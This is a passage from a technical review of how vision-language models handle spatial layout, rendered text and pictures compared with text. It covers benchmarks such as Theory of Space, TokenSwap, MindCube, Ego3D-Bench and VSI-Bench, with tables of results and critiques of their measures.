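Here N is the number of objects in the scene, K is the number the model has placed, RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and L measures how far the objects lie from the origin. A model that places all 12 objects with a typical error of a tenth of L scores about 90%. If it places nine perfectly and leaves out three, it scores 75%. The facing score is the share of objects with the correct facing.

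| Measure, in per cent | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini, text | Gemini, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing of newly seen objects | 100 | 33.5 | 99.9 | 43.8 |
| Position of newly seen objects | 86.8 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
| Facing in the final map | 91.0 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 32.2 |
| Position in the final map | 75.1 | 42.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| Facing no worse than one turn earlier | 96.7 | 65.4 | 90.8 | 61.8 |
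| Position no worse than one turn earlier | 67.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 62.0 |

GPT-5.2's 33.5% for the orientation of newly seen objects is only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four compass directions. The models identified their own heading correctly 93% (GPT-5.2) and 99% (Gemini) of the time in the image world, but misjudged how the object in the picture was turned. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) supports this with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about object orientation. The 24 VLMs it covers scored near chance, including models that did well on general spatial benchmarks.

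The second weakness is instability. Models often replaced a correct entry with a worse one in a later turn, although nothing in the room had changed. Zhang and colleagues stress that this was worse with images. The difference is large for facing but fairly small for position, and even in text both models made a previously seen object's position worse in about a third of checks. The measure doesn't distinguish a one-cell slip from a large error, so these figures show how often the maps got worse but not by how much.

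GPT-5.2's position score fell from 72.4% for newly seen objects to 42.0% in the final map, but not all of that fall is forgetting, because the two scores count different objects. The first covers only objects that came into view. The second also counts objects the agent never found, through the factor K/N, and GPT-5.2 often missed parts of rooms.

In a further test, both models scored about 95% in both worlds when the researchers gave them the true map. Most of the loss must therefore come from building the layout, not from working out viewpoints and directions once the layout is known. The true map gives a model everything it needs as text, so the model no longer has to get anything from the pictures.

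The maps that models write are an imperfect guide to the spatial information they have. Asking a model to write its map before answering lowered its scores slightly, which suggests that the map left out information the model could otherwise use. Across scenes, map accuracy correlated with answer accuracy at 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini with images, and at 0.42 and 0.47 with text. Because these correlations are only moderate, the maps are better for showing what kinds of error occur than for predicting a particular answer.

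### One chair, from observation to answer

An invented example shows how a mistake about which way an object faces affects later answers. The agent starts out facing north. A chair stands three cells north and one cell west of the starting point, and faces east. A lamp stands three cells east and one cell north of the chair. After the tour, the model must say where the lamp would be for someone standing at the chair and facing the same way as the chair.

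In the text world, the report gives the chair's position as "front-slight-left" at "mid" distance, along with the direction it faces. The model copies these facts into its map. For someone at the chair looking east, the lamp is three cells ahead and one to the left, so the correct answer is "front-slight-left, mid".

In the image world, the model is shown a chair from the side. It has to tell the chair's front from its back, judge that the front points to the right of the picture, and combine this with its own heading to get "east". GPT-5.2 nearly always got its own heading right but usually recorded the wrong facing for a new object, so the error most likely comes from reading the picture. If it records "north" instead, then for someone at the chair looking north, the lamp would be one cell ahead and three to the right, well outside the 90-degree view. The distance is still right, which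 earns half a mark, but the direction is wrong, even though the model's geometry was correct after it misread the chair.

The same faulty map can still give the right answer to a different question. To find the compass direction from the chair to the lamp, the model needs only their two positions, so it can correctly answer "east". If it later moves the chair to another cell for no reason, that answer can also become wrong, so instability can add errors to those caused by poor perception.

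### After the objects move

In another experiment, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the first tour. They sent the agent back, with its record of that tour, to find out what had changed. They scored its answers using F1, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

In text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 98% to 99%. In images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% on moved objects and 14.3% on turned ones, and Gemini scored 82.5% and 23.9%. The image agents were also slow to recognise that they had finished. GPT-5.2 took another 6.2 steps on average after seeing the last changed object, compared with 0.55 in text.

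Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to "belief inertia", a tendency to keep an old belief despite new evidence. After an object was turned, GPT-5.2 still recorded its old facing direction 68.9% of the time with images, compared with 5.5% with text. For Gemini, the figures were 51.1% and 7.9%.

The measure can't separate inertia from poor perception. A model that can't tell a chair's front from its side has no visible reason to change its entry when the chair turns. A model that wrote "north" for every object would show 100% inertia even if it had no memory of the first tour. Since the image agents had trouble telling which way objects faced on the first tour, poor perception probably explains at least part of the 68.9%.

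The evidence from moved objects is better, because the position measure is positive only when the remaining error points back towards where the model previously thought the object was. The measure also gives less weight to cases where the new estimate is far from the old one. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 in images and 12.5 in text, and Gemini scored 14.4 and 5.7, so old estimates influenced new ones, more strongly in images. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents carrying out simulated household tasks. It examines 100 cases in which an agent ignored a new observation in its reasoning. The agent had formed a wrong belief immediately after acting, and the observation that followed shifted it only slightly. Because the cases were selected for this neglect, they show what happens when an agent ignores evidence, but not how often agents do so.

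### How fair the comparison is

As in SpatialEval, the text gives the agent the results of perception, and here it also states which way objects face. GPT-5.2's 100% score for facing in text therefore shows only that it can copy a stated fact. The gap between the text and image worlds measures errors in perceiving the scene and the later errors they cause. It doesn't show that a model reasons worse about space when the same knowledge comes from a picture.

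Images do, however, provide some information that the text lacks. The text gives positions only in broad ranges, while a picture shows exactly where an object appears, and only the image agents receive reference pictures. Image agents do poorly despite these advantages, but the comparison still doesn't separate perception from reasoning. A cleaner test would add errors to the text reports as often as image agents misread pictures. The text world has an option for adding noise to directions and distances, and the test would also need a similar option for facing. If text agents then scored about 60%, misperception would account for nearly all of the gap, but if they scored well above that, something else about working from images would have to explain the rest.

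A 2026 follow-up, *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, separates the two weaknesses more clearly. It traces the gap between text and image agents to a perception problem specific to VLMs, concentrated in object orientation, and to unstable beliefs, which affect both kinds of agent at comparable rates. This fits the position scores in *Theory of Space*, where text agents also made their maps worse over time. If unstable beliefs are about equally common in both kinds of agent, they lower both scores and can't by themselves produce a large difference between them, though they can make the effects of a perception error worse.

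The follow-up also tests a remedy in which separate agents read the images and a map outside the main model stores the results. This made the maps more accurate for all three frontier models tested, but answers improved only in more capable models and otherwise stayed the same or got worse. The follow-up attributes this to coverage, the share of objects that make it onto the map, because even an accurate map can't help with objects missing from it. Coverage depends on how well the agent explores. Three models are too few to establish how capable a model must be to benefit, but the mixed results show that correcting perception and storage isn't always enough to improve answers.

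### Results from later models

Newer models do much better at combining photographs of real rooms. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 994 questions about 72 scanned indoor scenes. Its main results cover the 962 questions for which an agent could see all the evidence within its 40 steps. When models were shown every view along the shortest useful route, with the camera's position and heading in text, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.6%. On a smaller set of questions, with only the necessary views and no positions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% and people scored 82.5%. The percentages are not directly comparable with those in *Theory of Space* because the questions differ, but matching people on image-based layout questions is a marked change from the earlier 39-point deficit.

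Exploring is still harder than interpreting a good set of views. When the models chose their own routes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 68.7%. They could see only the starting picture and the eight most recent ones, although they still had a text record of their movements. Liu and colleagues also asked two models where the objects were. GPT-6.1 Terra gave a position for 91.4% of the objects it had seen whose pictures were still available, but for only 14.6% of those whose pictures had gone. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 90.8% to 47.2%, and its typical error for the objects it still placed rose from 0.5 to 2.1 metres. These losses have a different cause from the drift in *Theory of Space*, because here the researchers took the pictures away. Claude Opus 5.5 was less affected, and its score on answerable questions fell only from 87% to 83% once the evidence was out of view.

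Precise mapping also remains difficult. In *SpatialScout* (2026), agents choose their own viewpoints and then locate objects in a shared coordinate system. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area or volume they cover together. The best model averaged 41.71%, and only 3.25% of targets scored above 90%.

These results don't show whether newer models can tell which way an object faces. Liu and colleagues define a viewpoint by naming two objects, such as standing at the stool and facing the washing machine, so a model can answer without knowing which side of the stool is its front. Their benchmark also has no text version of the rooms, so it doesn't measure the size of the modality gap in these models.

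## Why the same content is harder to use as pixels

Neither SpatialEval nor *Theory of Space* can fully separate misreading a picture from reasoning badly about what it shows. Several experiments from 2026 come closer by keeping the content fixed and changing either how it is drawn or what the model writes before it answers. Their results suggest that models struggle with different kinds of picture for different reasons.

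### The same grid as characters and as squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, made fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, with between 24 and 94 cells filled, and drew each grid in two ways. One version has a full stop for every empty cell and a # for every filled one. The other has solid black squares on white, without gridlines. Both versions are image files, so both pass through the vision encoder. A smaller grid in the two forms looks like this:

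```
Characters       Filled squares

                 ┌──────────┐
  .##..          │  ████    │
  .##.#          │  ████  ██│
  ....#          │        ██│
  #....          │██        │
  ###..          │██████    │
                 └──────────┘
```

In the character version, every cell has its own mark, including the empty ones. In the image version, a reader has to work out that the black bar at the bottom is three cells wide and the gap in the second row is one cell wide.

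Levental asked three models to write out the grids by looking at them, without code or image tools. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Model | Characters: cells correct | Characters: F1 | Squares: cells correct | Squares: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 65.9 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 28.7 |

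The share of correct cells makes the squares results look better than they are. On average 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a model that always reported an empty grid would have got about 73% of the cells right. Claude and ChatGPT did worse than that, and Gemini only matched it. F1 is more informative here because an empty answer scores zero. Claude reported about 45 filled cells per grid, and placing that many at random on an average grid would give an F1 of about 23%, not far below Claude's 29.6%.

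A model can see some of the pattern and still get a low F1. If someone copied the small grid above perfectly but one column too far to the right, F1 would be 44%, and only 60% of the cells would be correct, the same share as for an empty grid. Levental reports that Claude often found roughly the right region but put the cells in the wrong places within it. ChatGPT reported too many cells on dense grids (112 to 133 where there were 78 to 94) and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini was the best of the three on the five sparsest grids of squares, with an average F1 of 68.0%, but on denser grids it wrote the same L-shaped pattern whatever the picture showed.

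The encoder and the task are the same in both conditions, so the difference must lie in how the models handle characters. VLMs are trained heavily on reading documents, so they can transcribe a row of dots and hashes as a line of text. A row of black and white areas has no ready transcription, so the model has to recover each position from less precise visual features. Levental suggests that models behave "as if" they had one route for text and another for everything else, but presents this as a description of their behaviour rather than their internal structure.

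A follow-up on three of the grids supports the idea. Levental first replaced the dots and hashes with the Unicode characters for white and black squares, which look much like the painted squares. F1 was between 69% and 77% for the three models. Levental then put a small 1 in each black cell of the painted grids and a 0 in each white one. Claude's F1 rose from about 35% to 79.6%, and Gemini's from about 29% to 85.7%. Levental describes the labels as harmful to ChatGPT, but its reported score also rose, from about 39% to 51.1%. The black areas stayed in the same places, so the cells can't have been too small or too blurred for the models to locate.

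Another possible explanation is that characters and labels help by giving every cell a separate mark to count. A star or circle drawn in each cell would do the same without being text, and Levental names such symbols as a future test. Gridlines raised Claude's F1 by only three points, which suggests that showing the cell boundaries is not enough, but gridlines leave the cells empty. Each model had only one scored run per condition, through its public website. The gaps of 34 to 54 points are too large for this to matter much, but the differences between models are less certain.

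### Text in an image, and working that goes missing

Models sometimes do far worse with a picture of clear text than with the text itself, which suggests that reading the text is not the only difficulty. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of that text. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed text and 30.7% with images. Its average response shrank from 617 characters to 32.

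One problem concerns a hiker on a 12-mile trail who has covered 6 miles in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. When given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole walk should take 3 hours, which leaves one hour for the last 6 miles, and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. When given it as an image, the model wrote only an answer, 12.

Sun and colleagues sorted 5,245 wrong answers into categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with images, and formatting errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the models can read the image but tend not to work through the problem. The categories alone are weak evidence for this, because the same share of a larger number of mistakes still means more mistakes of that kind.

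The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers added the sentence "Please think step-by-step." to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 87.0% without any training. When the model transcribed the image and then solved its own transcription in a separate query, it scored 94.8%. The researchers also trained the language backbone on images of problems paired with the correct solutions the model had produced from text. Accuracy from images rose to 92.7%, compared with 94.1% from text. The vision encoder was frozen during this training, so its output must already have contained the words and numbers the model needed.

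This collapse doesn't happen in all VLMs. With the whole problem in the image, only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B lost much accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% from text and 96.5% from the image. Pixtral-12B scored only 3.8% even from text, where its responses were already short, so the image didn't cause its low accuracy. Small format changes can also cause the collapse. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when both the question and the answer instruction were in the image, but 4.5% when the instruction came as text beside it. Its ability to read the question is unlikely to have changed that much, so the format probably triggered a habit of answering immediately.

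Text is sometimes easier to use as pixels. On QASPER, which asks questions about scientific papers, every model tested did better with images of the original pages than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with the images and 51.9% with the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because real pages resemble the documents in the models' training data. The page layout may also help. Unfamiliar lettering can make text harder to use, and a handwriting font lowered accuracy by up to 38 points, even though two of the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong when transcribing it.

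### TIGER: loss in reading and loss in reasoning

While developing a training method called TIGER, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, tested whether the gap disappears when models write out their working. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in every condition on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Responses to images were about as long as responses to text. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 985 tokens from images and 949 from text, but still scored 4.7 points lower from images. That loss is much smaller than the 63 points on GSM8K. The problems differ, but the comparison suggests that missing working causes most of the large drops and that a smaller loss remains even when models write it out.

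To locate the remaining loss, Lau and colleagues define three accuracies. The first, accᵗ, is accuracy on the original text, and accᵛ is accuracy on an image of that text. For the third, accᵉˣᵗ, the model transcribes the image and then solves its own transcription as text. They call the loss from replacing the original text with the transcription the perception-control gap:

Δ_perc = accᵗ − accᵉˣᵗ

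The total loss then splits into two parts:

accᵗ − accᵛ = Δ_perc + (accᵉˣᵗ − accᵛ)

The second part is the accuracy the model loses by working directly from the image instead of from its own transcription. In the paper's terms, a model has a "reasoning-access gap" when it does about as well from its transcription as from the original text, and better than from the image (accᵉˣᵗ ≈ accᵗ > accᵛ), especially if its transcriptions are accurate. Such a model can read the image and solve the problem, but doesn't make full use of its ability when given the problem as an image.

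The two parts can change separately, as they do for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Lau and colleagues drew each problem once in an ordinary layout and once in a square image. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| | Ordinary image | Square image |
|---|---|---|
| accᵗ (original text) | 50.87 | 50.87 |
| accᵉˣᵗ (own transcription) | 52.93 | 47.93 |
| accᵛ (image) | 39.93 | 35.07 |
| Total loss, accᵗ − accᵛ | 10.94 | 15.80 |
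| Reading, Δ_perc | −2.06 | 2.94 |
| Remainder, accᵉˣᵗ − accᵛ | 13.00 | 12.86 |

With the ordinary image, the model did slightly better from its own transcription than from the original text, so the reading term is negative and the remainder is larger than the total loss. With the square layout, the total loss was about five points larger. The reading term accounts for all of that increase, and the remainder stayed at about 13 points.

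The remainder may reflect some misreading as well as reasoning, because a model told to copy every symbol may read more carefully than one told to solve the problem. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe the image in detail before solving the problem, all in one response, raised its score from 39.9% to 52.1% and removed its gap. The same request changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point, so careless reading may account for much of the difficulty in one model and little of it in others.

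Lau and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed 133 of the 144 problems it got wrong from images. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly, so most of its mistakes would fall among those anyway. It also got about 122 problems wrong when given the text.

In the same experiment, all four models scored 1.9 to 7.6 points lower with the text and the ordinary image together than with the text alone, even though the image contained the same words.

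The gap is smaller in newer models but hasn't disappeared. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost between 2.1 and 2.8 points on MATH-500, and between 4.2 and 10.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lau and colleagues give no transcription scores for these models, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from reading and how much from reasoning.

### Pictures in place of words

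Most pictures contain no text to transcribe. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual words with generated pictures in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For instance, a question about drawing aces from a pack of cards has pictures of aces and cards in place of those words. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested lost accuracy, by 19.6 points on average. In a closer analysis of nine models, the average loss was 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more.

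Pictures take up many more tokens than the words they replace, so the longer input might have lowered scores. To check, Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. All nine models stayed within one point of their text-only scores. In SpatialEval, by contrast, some older models scored much lower when the researchers added an image of random noise to a text description that was sufficient on its own.

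A second control used an image of the word itself in place of each picture. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with ordinary text, 97.6% with images of words and 90.3% with pictures of things. For seven of the nine models, at least 72% of the total drop in score came with the switch from images of words to pictures of things. The other two were weak models that already had trouble with images of words. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, scored 71.0% with text, 31.5% with images of words and 30.1% with pictures of things. Most models, then, can use an image of a word in the middle of a sentence but have more trouble working out which concept a picture of an object stands for.

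Some of that trouble comes from ambiguous pictures. A picture of a spaniel could stand for "spaniel", "dog" or "pet". Two people choosing the intended concept from four options were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of 213 pictures. If one picture in ten is unclear and a question has 4.6 pictures, about 38% of questions will contain at least one unclear picture. Many of those questions can still be answered, and Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from captions of the pictures. But when they rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter, the smallest loss of any model rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. The order of the nine models they retested stayed the same, so the benchmark ranks models more reliably than it measures the exact size of the loss.

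Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and non-reasoning models lost 25.5. Asking non-reasoning models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce the loss, which grew by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for the 8B version. A similar prompt had recovered 56 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered arithmetic problems. Writing out the steps helps a great deal when a model has read the numbers and skipped the arithmetic, but less when it has misinterpreted a picture, because the later steps start from the same mistake.

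### Does the picture come in too late?

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that a VLM's early layers work mainly on the text and that information from the picture comes in only near the end, which leaves little room to reason about it. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, they replaced the picture's vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. This barely changed the output, whereas doing the same with the text vectors changed it drastically.

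This result fits their account because it suggests that the picture's vectors change little through most of the network. It also fits Wu and colleagues' nearly opposite account, in which picture content moves into the positions of the question's words. After that, overwriting the picture's own positions would make little difference, even if the model had used the picture early on.

A second test doesn't settle the question either. Shanbhag and colleagues switched off the attention heads (the parts of each layer that draw information from other positions) that attended most to the picture. With 20 heads off, the share of acceptable captions fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. The study covers three fairly small models and 100 to 200 examples, and it doesn't compare accuracy on the same problem presented as text and as an image. Late arrival also couldn't explain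 the squares experiment by itself, because the hashes and the black squares both enter the model as picture vectors.

### Which explanation fits which picture

For rendered text, the best-supported explanation is that some models skip the written reasoning steps when the question is an image. A smaller part of the loss comes from worse reasoning even when they do write the steps out. Training can largely repair this. TIGER collects problems that a model solves from text but fails from an image, then applies reinforcement learning to the image versions. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.9% to 82.4% on the images of MATH-500, above its original text score of 75.5%. Only part of that gain came from closing the gap between text and images, since the same training on text versions of the problems raised the image score to 79.3%.

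These gains carry over unevenly to pictures that contain more than text. On MathVerse, the benchmark of problems with diagrams, TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 54.5% to 65.8%, perhaps partly because much of the information in those problems is in the wording. On RoboSpatial-Home, which tests spatial relations in indoor scenes, the four models gained 0.6 to 2.6 points. When Sun and colleagues trained models on the models' own text solutions, scores changed by at most 1.3 points on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question, including figures, into an image.

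With pictures of objects, the main difficulty is identifying which concept is meant, and training on such pictures reduces it. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on text with some words replaced by generated pictures. The model then lost 16.7 points on their benchmark, compared with 26.8 after training on the same material with the words left in. They caution that training on natural images may not carry over to reading text in images.

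Geometric layout is the case closest to the main question, and it has the weakest remedy. The digits in Levental's squares helped, but a program needs to be given the filled cells before it can put a 1 in each. The labels are useful for diagnosis, but as an aid they supply the information the model is supposed to extract from the image. Printing names on objects in a real scene would be more practical, though a name doesn't give an object's depth or show which way it faces. Longer reasoning can't correct orientation errors like those in *Theory of Space* either, unless the model processes the picture again and interprets it differently.

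SpatialEval's grid of animals combines two of these cases, because a model has to recognise each animal and also locate it in the right cell. A version with the animals' names printed in the cells would help separate them. If accuracy rose to the level of the written grid, the likely problem would be recognising the animals, though Levental's results suggest that printed words would also make the positions easier to read. A third version, with simple coloured shapes instead of animals, would show how well models locate easily recognised things that have no text on them.

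## When images do add information: captions, blind tests and benchmark shortcuts

In SpatialEval's generated tasks and in *Theory of Space*, a program wrote the text from the true layout, so the text contained what the model needed. Someone who captions a photograph doesn't know what questions will follow and may leave out a detail needed to answer them. Models did worse when researchers replaced photographs with such captions. Images have also helped models when their text contained mistakes.

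### Captions in place of photographs

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions about small sets of photographs. In each set, the camera turns on the spot, moves around a group of objects, or photographs a central object from several sides. Most questions are about something outside the current view, so the model has to combine photographs. Five people averaged 94.55% on a smaller set of questions covering every category, so the photographs contain nearly all the information a person needs.

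In one test, three VLMs answered from brief or dense machine-written captions of the photographs. The brief captions came from the prompt "Describe this image briefly", and the dense ones came from a prompt to include detail and the spatial relationships between objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Brief captions | Dense captions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.17 | 35.92 | 47.08 |
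| RoboBrain-8B | 33.92 | 35.58 | 41.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.00 | 28.75 | 32.33 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 12.91 points when brief captions replaced the photographs and 11.16 when dense ones did. Guessing gives about 32% on the full benchmark, so the model did little better than chance with captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already at chance with the photographs, so its result is weak evidence of what captions lose. All nine accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,200. If there were 1,200 questions, each model answered only 20 or 21 more correctly with dense captions than with brief ones, which could be luck.

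By contrast, models did far better with SpatialEval's 1,000-word captions than with the photographs, but people wrote those captions, and each question concerned only one photograph.

### What a caption leaves out

One MindCube scene has a white jar in a bedroom, with a camera on each side of it. Seen from above, the layout is:

```
                      clothes rack

                        camera 3
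  white headboard  camera 2  JAR  camera 4  table with cups
                        camera 1

                    floral bed sheet
```

Each camera points at the jar and shows the object behind it. Camera 1 shows the clothes rack, camera 2 the table, camera 3 the bed sheet and camera 4 the headboard. The question is which of these four objects is to the left of the jar from camera 4. Camera 4 points towards the left of the diagram, so its left is the bottom of the diagram, and the answer is the bed sheet seen from camera 3.

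According to the question, the photographs show the jar from the front, left, back and right, so four short captions would be enough text if each named the object behind the jar. But a captioner has no reason to mention the background, and might describe the third photograph as "a white jar on a table".

Suppose the captions for cameras 2 and 4 name the table and the headboard, while those for cameras 1 and 3 mention only the jar. The bed sheet and the clothes rack are then equally likely answers, so the photographs add 1 bit of information. If no caption mentions the background, the photographs add 2 bits. If only the third caption leaves it out, the reader can find the answer by elimination, and the photographs add nothing.

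Complete text doesn't help much if the model can't use it. Wang, Yin and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a map with the true coordinates of the objects and cameras. When the model answered directly, it scored 32.00% with the map and 37.81% with the photographs. When it reasoned first, it scored 41.43% and 40.48%. The paper's list of conditions describes the map as the only scene information, but its sample prompt also includes the photographs. Either way, the text was enough to determine the answers, and the model still got most of them wrong.

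### Ego3D-Bench: a map with mistakes

*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ego3D-Bench, a benchmark of more than 8,600 questions about street scenes, each photographed by five to seven cameras on a car. The questions cover distances, directions, movement and travel times. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer from each view separately or from general knowledge, such as the usual size of a familiar object.

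GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless averaged 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, compared with 58.8% with them and 37.5% for chance. The blind score is probably high partly because the questions specify which camera shows each object. In one template, the front view faces north, and the question is whether the car would get closer to an object in a given view if it moved a few metres in a given direction. If the object is in the front view and the car moves north, the answer is almost certainly yes, whatever the picture shows.

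The five-point gain also reflects how little these models extracted from the images, since people scored 85.3% on a sample of the questions.

Gholami and colleagues then gave models a written map that other software had made from the same images. A detection program finds the objects named in the question, and a second program estimates their distance from the camera. The software uses each object's position in the image and its estimated distance to calculate 3D coordinates, and converts the coordinates from all the cameras into one system centred on the car. It then adjusts the scale using things of known size, such as a person about 1.7 metres tall.

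The table compares two sizes of InternVL3, an open VLM, under three conditions. It shows multiple-choice accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the typical error in metres on questions whose answer is a distance.

| Model | Images only | Map only | Map and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 43.1 (27.2) | 53.1 (11.4) | 60.1 (8.0) |
| InternVL3-14B | 51.7 (17.6) | 55.6 (10.8) | 66.1 (7.7) |

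The last entry for the 14B model comes from the paper's main results. The table for this experiment instead gives 68.0 (8.5), the 38B model's main results.

The models did better with the map alone than with the images alone, consistent with the earlier comparisons of text with pictures. But adding the images to the map raised accuracy by 7.0 points for the smaller model and 10.5 for the larger one. In SpatialEval, by contrast, adding a matching picture to a correct description made little difference on average for the proprietary models.

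Gholami and colleagues attribute the gain to errors in the map. The detector sometimes marks the wrong object or misses the right one. If a question is about a pedestrian in a red hat and the map lists two pedestrians under that description, only the picture can show which one has the hat. A written yes-or-no fact that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a picture that shows the answer clearly removes all of it.

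Their other results fit this account. Replacing the estimated map with the true one raised InternVL3-8B from 60.1% to 79.4% and cut its distance error to 1.3 metres, so mistakes in the estimated map had been hurting its performance. A direct test would give the model the true map with and without the images, but Gholami and colleagues don't report that comparison. If errors in the map are the whole explanation, the images should add almost nothing to the true map.

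The camera images helped InternVL3-8B, but the model used the estimated map better as text than as a drawing. It scored 60.1% with the text version and 50.9% with the drawing.

### VSI-Bench and what a model can guess

Jihan Yang and colleagues designed VSI-Bench to test spatial understanding of indoor videos. It has 5,130 questions about 288 scanned scenes. Some ask for a number, such as the number of chairs, the length of a sofa, the distance between two objects or the size of a room. Others are multiple-choice questions about directions, routes or which object is nearest. VSI-Bench has become a standard test for models trained on spatial questions, so its weaknesses affect many published results.

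For numerical questions, a guess earns a tenth of a mark for each of ten error limits that it meets:

score = (number of limits t in {50%, 45%, …, 5%} for which |guess − truth| / truth < t) / 10

Beds in VSI-Bench average 216 centimetres and vary little, so a model can score well on them without watching the video. If it guesses 216 centimetres for a 200-centimetre bed, its error is 8%, which meets every error limit except the 5% one and scores 90%.

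Counting has a similar problem. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that the correct answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2" and that always answering "2" scores 62%. The score is nine points above 53% mostly because "2" earns 40% credit when the correct answer is "3".

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of non-visual shortcuts: general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, and statistical regularities in the benchmark itself. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. These patterns aren't general knowledge, but a model can learn them from similar questions.

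Brown and colleagues tested how well a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, could learn to guess the answers by training it on the test questions. They split each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested every part, so the model never trained on a question before answering it. The scores below are percentages, all obtained without images.

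| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen to need the image, shows why the extra step matters. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would look equally safe in a blind test. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training added nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from what it already knew.

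Similar worries are about as old as visual question answering. As Brown and colleagues recount, Allan Jabri, Armand Joulin and Laurens van der Maaten found in 2016 that on Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark, models given only the question and the candidate answers could compete with models that were also given the image. A year later, the second version of the VQA benchmark paired each question with two similar images with different answers, so a model that guessed from the wording alone would be wrong on at least one of them.

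### Two wrong conclusions from one shortcut

A shortcut can make images look less useful, and spatial training more effective, than they really are. For example, suppose a model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly with pictures and 25% without them. It then trains on similar questions and learns a pattern that reveals the answers to half of them without the pictures, but it gets no better at reading pictures. With pictures it now scores 75%, because it answers all of the guessable half and 50% of the rest correctly. Without them it scores 62.5%. Its spatial ability appears to have risen by 25 points, and the value of the pictures appears to have fallen from 25 points to 12.5.

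Brown and colleagues found part of this pattern in a real model. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions they had generated from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms. They also made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing questions whose answers are easy to guess, such as those about objects close to the average size for their type. Scores are in per cent.

| | With video | Blind | Difference |
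|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original benchmark, training raised the score with video by 20.4 points and the blind score, without video, by 18.8. The 20.4-point gain alone is therefore weak evidence of a large improvement in spatial understanding. The 1.6-point difference may understate how much of the gain involved the video, because the model may use the video to work out some answers that it would guess correctly without it.

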